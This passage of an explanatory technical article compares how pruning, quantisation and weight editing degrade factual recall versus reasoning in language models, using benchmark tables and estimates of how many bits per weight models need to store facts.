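| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
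| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a source article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 93% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The two TriviaQA rows are the most useful to compare because they use the same kind of question. The model lost much less accuracy when it could read the answer than when it had to remember it.

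Rarer facts were more vulnerable. Accuracy changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. The ranking by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier model trained on different text.

Arithmetic is hard to classify because it follows rules, but the edit still impaired it. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score also fell by a third on a set of advanced mathematics questions but did not change on computer science questions from the same exam. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes the high-curvature components as holding "reasoning-like structure", but that description does not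 cover calculation.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many individual sums, or it may calculate with precise components that few other tasks use. They cite earlier work that attributes arithmetic in language models to narrow heuristics, and other work that finds trigonometric structure like the rotation method in modular addition.

### What curvature says about compactness

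If a language model did add by rotation, its rule would be compact, but only text containing sums would use the components that carry it out. Their average curvature would therefore be low, so the edit would remove them along with the memorised passages. Low curvature shows only that typical text rarely depends on a component, which may belong to a compact rule rather than a long list of stored answers.

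A component with high curvature has to be set more precisely, so it takes more bits to describe. But a few shared components could still take fewer bits in total than thousands of narrow ones. Merullo and colleagues did not count the components each ability needs or measure how precisely each component must be set, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

Their results show that the model can reason about a text without many of the components it needs for recitation. This fits the idea that general skills share a limited set of components, while each memorised passage adds its own. But the edit changed only three of the model's 32 layers, so the surviving skills may also rely on many components in the other 29.

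### Recall often fails first

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) ran a less targeted test in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. They pruned weights from most of the matrices in four models with 13 to 33 billion weights, and recorded how much they could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5 percent of its original value.

The models could lose at most 30 to 40 percent of their weights and still answer questions from memory. This limit was 50 to 60 percent when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and 70 percent when the passage contradicted a real fact and the models had to follow the passage. The models could also lose 60 to 70 percent of their weights and still infer a rule from 32 examples in the prompt, such as one that sorts lists of four numbers into two groups.

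A second pruning method and another family of models gave the same order, though with lower limits on pruning. Model size had a similar effect among models trained separately on the same amount of text. A model with 13 billion weights was noticeably worse at recall than one with 30 billion, but 6.7 billion weights were enough when the prompt contained the answer.

Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs more weights to store more facts, but can use a small set of weights to learn from the examples in any prompt. This is close to the claim that general skills are stored more compactly.

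The scoring also favours the rule-learning task, where random guessing gets half the answers right. If accuracy there falls from 80 to 76 percent, the score drops by only 5 percent, but the model loses 13 percent of its advantage over guessing. Comparing questions with and without a passage mostly avoids this problem, since the model has to write out the answer in both cases. That comparison shows that copying an answer from the passage is more robust than remembering it, which is a much narrower result than one about reasoning in general.

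### Reasoning sometimes fails first

Multi-step reasoning is a harder test than copying, and recent studies disagree about whether it outlasts recall. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, concluded that pruning harms knowledge more. They pruned versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning. These are the scores of a version with 70 billion weights:

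| Weights removed | AIME, competition mathematics (%) | FOLIO, logic (%) | MuSiQue, linked facts from memory (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 21.8 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 21.4 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 12.8 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 6.4 |

The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. At 40 percent, the model had lost over a third of its score on linked facts but only a tenth on competition mathematics. At 50 percent, it had lost more on mathematics (58 percent) than on linked facts (42 percent). The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so the drop from 63.3 to 56.7 at 40 percent amounts to two problems in a single run. MuSiQue, the test of linked facts, requires reasoning as well as recall because a model has to combine several facts.

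Rounding the same model's weights to three bits with GPTQ also harmed recall proportionally more than mathematics. Averaged over three runs, the mathematics score fell from 65.6 to 46.7 percent and the F1 score for recall fell from 21.6 to 11.9. At four bits, the mathematics score was unaffected, but the F1 score fell to 18.2. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, likewise found that quantisation usually reduces factual recall modestly, but occasionally improves it.

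Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, reached the opposite conclusion from tests on more than 40 datasets. After they removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, a common pruning method, it kept 84 percent of its average score on knowledge tests and 40 percent on reasoning tests. However, the knowledge tests were multiple choice, so even a ruined model would score about 25 percent on questions with four options. Measuring each score from the level of guessing changes the comparison:

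| Model and compression | Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Score kept | Kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, half pruned | MMLU | 61.4 | 40.6 | 66% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, half pruned | GSM8K | 76.8 | 19.5 | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, half pruned | MMLU | 71.8 | 67.0 | 93% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, half pruned | GSM8K | 86.7 | 75.8 | 87% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit GPTQ | MMLU | 61.4 | 61.4 | 100% | 100% |
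| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit GPTQ | GSM8K | 76.8 | 71.6 | 93% | 93% |

The gap between the exam questions in MMLU and the mathematics in GSM8K shrinks by more than half for the pruned Llama model and nearly disappears for the pruned Qwen model. Guessing does not explain the 4-bit result, where the MMLU score stayed the same and the GSM8K score fell. In that case, reasoning, or at least performance on GSM8K, was more fragile than performance on MMLU.

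### Differences between the tests

A long answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a problem takes ten steps and compression lowers the reliability of each from 99 to 95 percent, the chance of getting all ten right falls from 90 to 60 percent. For a one-step question, the chance of a correct answer falls only from 99 to 95 percent. Reasoning can therefore appear much more fragile than recall even if compression damages each step equally.

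In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*, Wang and Bagci (2026) measured how much the format of a test affects its results. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning, quantisation and random noise, and tested them on 16 tasks, asking the questions in four formats. Under random damage, the fitted rate of decline was 1.5 times higher when a model had to write an answer than when it only had to choose one. It was about eight times higher when the model had to write the answer twice in a fixed layout, mostly because models got the layout wrong before they got the content wrong.

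They also recalculated 13 published rankings of which abilities fail first. In nine of them, the gap between abilities shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for guessing or compared abilities within one format.

Tasks with short answers failed in a similar order under most kinds of damage. The order depended strongly on how much more probable the right answer was than the best wrong one in the undamaged model. It did not follow the division between facts and skills. Capitals of well-known countries were among the most robust items in every model, while sums became more fragile with every added number. Longer tasks did not fail in a consistent order, and mathematics with written reasoning became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models tested.

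The pruning method can also favour some abilities. Wanda and similar methods use sample text to decide which weights to remove. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes research that attributes some of the loss of reasoning ability to samples that do not resemble written reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues chose more suitable samples and improved the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50 percent. Retraining after pruning can mislead in a similar way. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that pruned models did reasonably well on GSM8K but often wrote nonsense on other tests. Their developers had usually retrained them on GSM8K.

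### Frequency and redundancy

General skills may survive damage because the training text contains more examples of them. Grammar appears in almost every sentence, while a particular company's chief executive may appear in only a few documents. Wang and Bagci found that, among facts the undamaged models knew, knowledge of a capital survived longer when the capital and its country occurred together more often in a large collection of web text, with a median rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation was only 0.08 in a control task where the prompt supplied the answers.

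A common fact is no more general than a rare one, so generality cannot explain its robustness. A fair comparison between skills and facts would have to match them for frequency, answer format and difficulty.

Robustness can be a sign that a model stores something less compactly. Suppose a rule needs three particular weights, and pruning removes 10 percent of all weights at random. The rule has a 73 percent chance of surviving. If the model holds four separate copies, the chance that at least one survives is 99.5 percent, but the copies take up four times as many weights.

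Conversely, a skill can be fragile because it depends on a small part of the network. Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights in one matrix in the last layer of a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 to three bits. The matrix contained 0.7 percent of the model's weights, but rounding it lowered average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 65 to 49 percent. Every answer has to pass through the last layer, so the experiment shows that reasoning depends on this matrix but not that the skill is stored there.

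Selective damage can show that recall and reasoning depend on different weights, but it can't show which takes fewer bits to store. If recall fails first, the model may store facts less compactly, or it may have seen them less often or hold fewer copies of them. If reasoning fails first, it may still be stored more compactly than the facts.

### Two bits per weight for facts

Researchers can count the bits in facts more directly if they invent the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. They trained models on the biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits the models would need to store to recall the facts as accurately as they did.

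One person's details take about 47 bits, not counting the name, when there are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, so those details occupied the equivalent of 23 or 24 weights. Storing details for twice as many people takes twice as many weights. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) likewise states that a model with fewer bits available per random fact than the fact contains must get some facts wrong, even if it saw them all in training.

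The models used this space quite efficiently. Rounding their weights to eight bits did not reduce how much factual information they stored, so each eight-bit weight held about two bits of facts. Rounding to four bits reduced this to 0.7 bits per weight. Facts take up a lot of a model mainly because they contain a lot of information, and less because the model stores them inefficiently.

The figure of 2 bits also depends on training. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text and the model saw each useful fact only 100 times, its capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Starting every useful text with a special marker reduced that loss to a factor of two. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the 2-bit figure with the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured to give a range of 2 to 4 bits.

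None of these studies gives a comparable figure for a skill, and their method would not produce one. Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate the minimum number of bits needed to store their facts because the facts were random. Correct answers in modular addition don't show how many bits a model used, because it could get the same answers from a full table or a short rule.

Small models can provide an upper limit on the number of bits a skill requires, just as compressed files do for Kolmogorov complexity. If a model with a million eight-bit weights can add perfectly, then addition takes at most eight million bits, plus the bits needed to describe the network's design. The lower limit for a skill that follows a short rule is so small that it is little help in estimating how many bits a real model uses.
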